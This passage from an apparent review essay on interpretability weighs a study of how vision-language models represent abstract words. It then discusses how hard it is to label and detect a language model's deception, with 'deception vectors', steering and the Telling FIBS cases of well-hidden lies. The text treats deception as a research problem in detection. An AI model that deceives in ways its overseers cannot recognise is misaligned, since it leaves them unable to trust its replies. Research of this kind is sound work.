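Roy and colleagues also measured how widely each model spreads its attention over the surrounding words, because psychologists have argued that people need more context to understand abstract words. The models spread their attention slightly more widely for abstract words. The average correlation between concreteness and spread was −0.12 for the smaller text model and −0.16 for its vision counterpart, and −0.02 and −0.10 for the larger pair. Even a correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation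 in spread.

Other results give less support to the idea that pictures help mainly with concrete words. The researchers measured how tightly words with similar concreteness cluster together. Their figures show a slightly larger improvement in the vision models for the most abstract words than for the most concrete, although they describe the improvement as largest for the most concrete. In the smaller pair of models, the spread fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract words and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete. The measure is also doubtful, because it uses angles in a two-dimensional plot whose origin has no meaning.

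It is also uncertain whether vision caused the differences. Roy and colleagues mention that they tested only one family of models and could not rule out an effect of word frequency. More seriously, Meta said when it released these models in 2024 that it had left the language model's parameters unchanged while training the parts that handle images. If so, training on images should have had little effect on how the models answer questions without images, and the gain of nearly ten percentage points needs another explanation. The study is therefore weak evidence about what images add, and it doesn't show that text-only models lack abstract concepts.

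### What text makes expressible

Text most clearly improves recognition, one of the five conditions for expressibility. Readers can agree that a story is about a betrayal or that an answer is flattering, whereas viewers of a photograph would struggle to agree on whether it shows "loyalty". But readers can't recognise a model's well-hidden lie, and *Telling FIBS* deliberately selected cases in which nobody could recognise the deception from the text.

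Whether a text carries information about a concept depends on whose state the concept describes. A letter that says "I love you" is only a partial record of its writer, as a wedding photograph is of a couple, so there is a similar limit on how accurately a model can judge the writer's feelings from it. If the concept is whether the model itself is lying, researchers with access to the model may have all the relevant evidence and still not know how to label its reply. The reply depends on the model's parameters, the text so far and some random sampling, and the researchers can rerun the model in as many other situations as they like. Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, and they accept that different attributions may predict it equally well. The reply may then have no single correct label, even though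 the text is not missing any information.

The experiments with negation show that extraction and encoding still have to be checked for each model and layer, even for a concept as easy to label as the truth of a simple statement. Steering shows that a direction can change a model's output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Xing and colleagues came closer to showing normal use by removing the emotion directions from a model's activations. This made the model considerably worse at recognising emotions than removing random directions did.

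Construct validity remains the hardest requirement to meet for deception. A user can check a sycophancy vector against new answers that any reader would call flattering. Checking a deception vector requires replies in which a model was trying to mislead someone, but no available source of labels rules out every other explanation, such as roleplay, a trained reflex or a changed belief.
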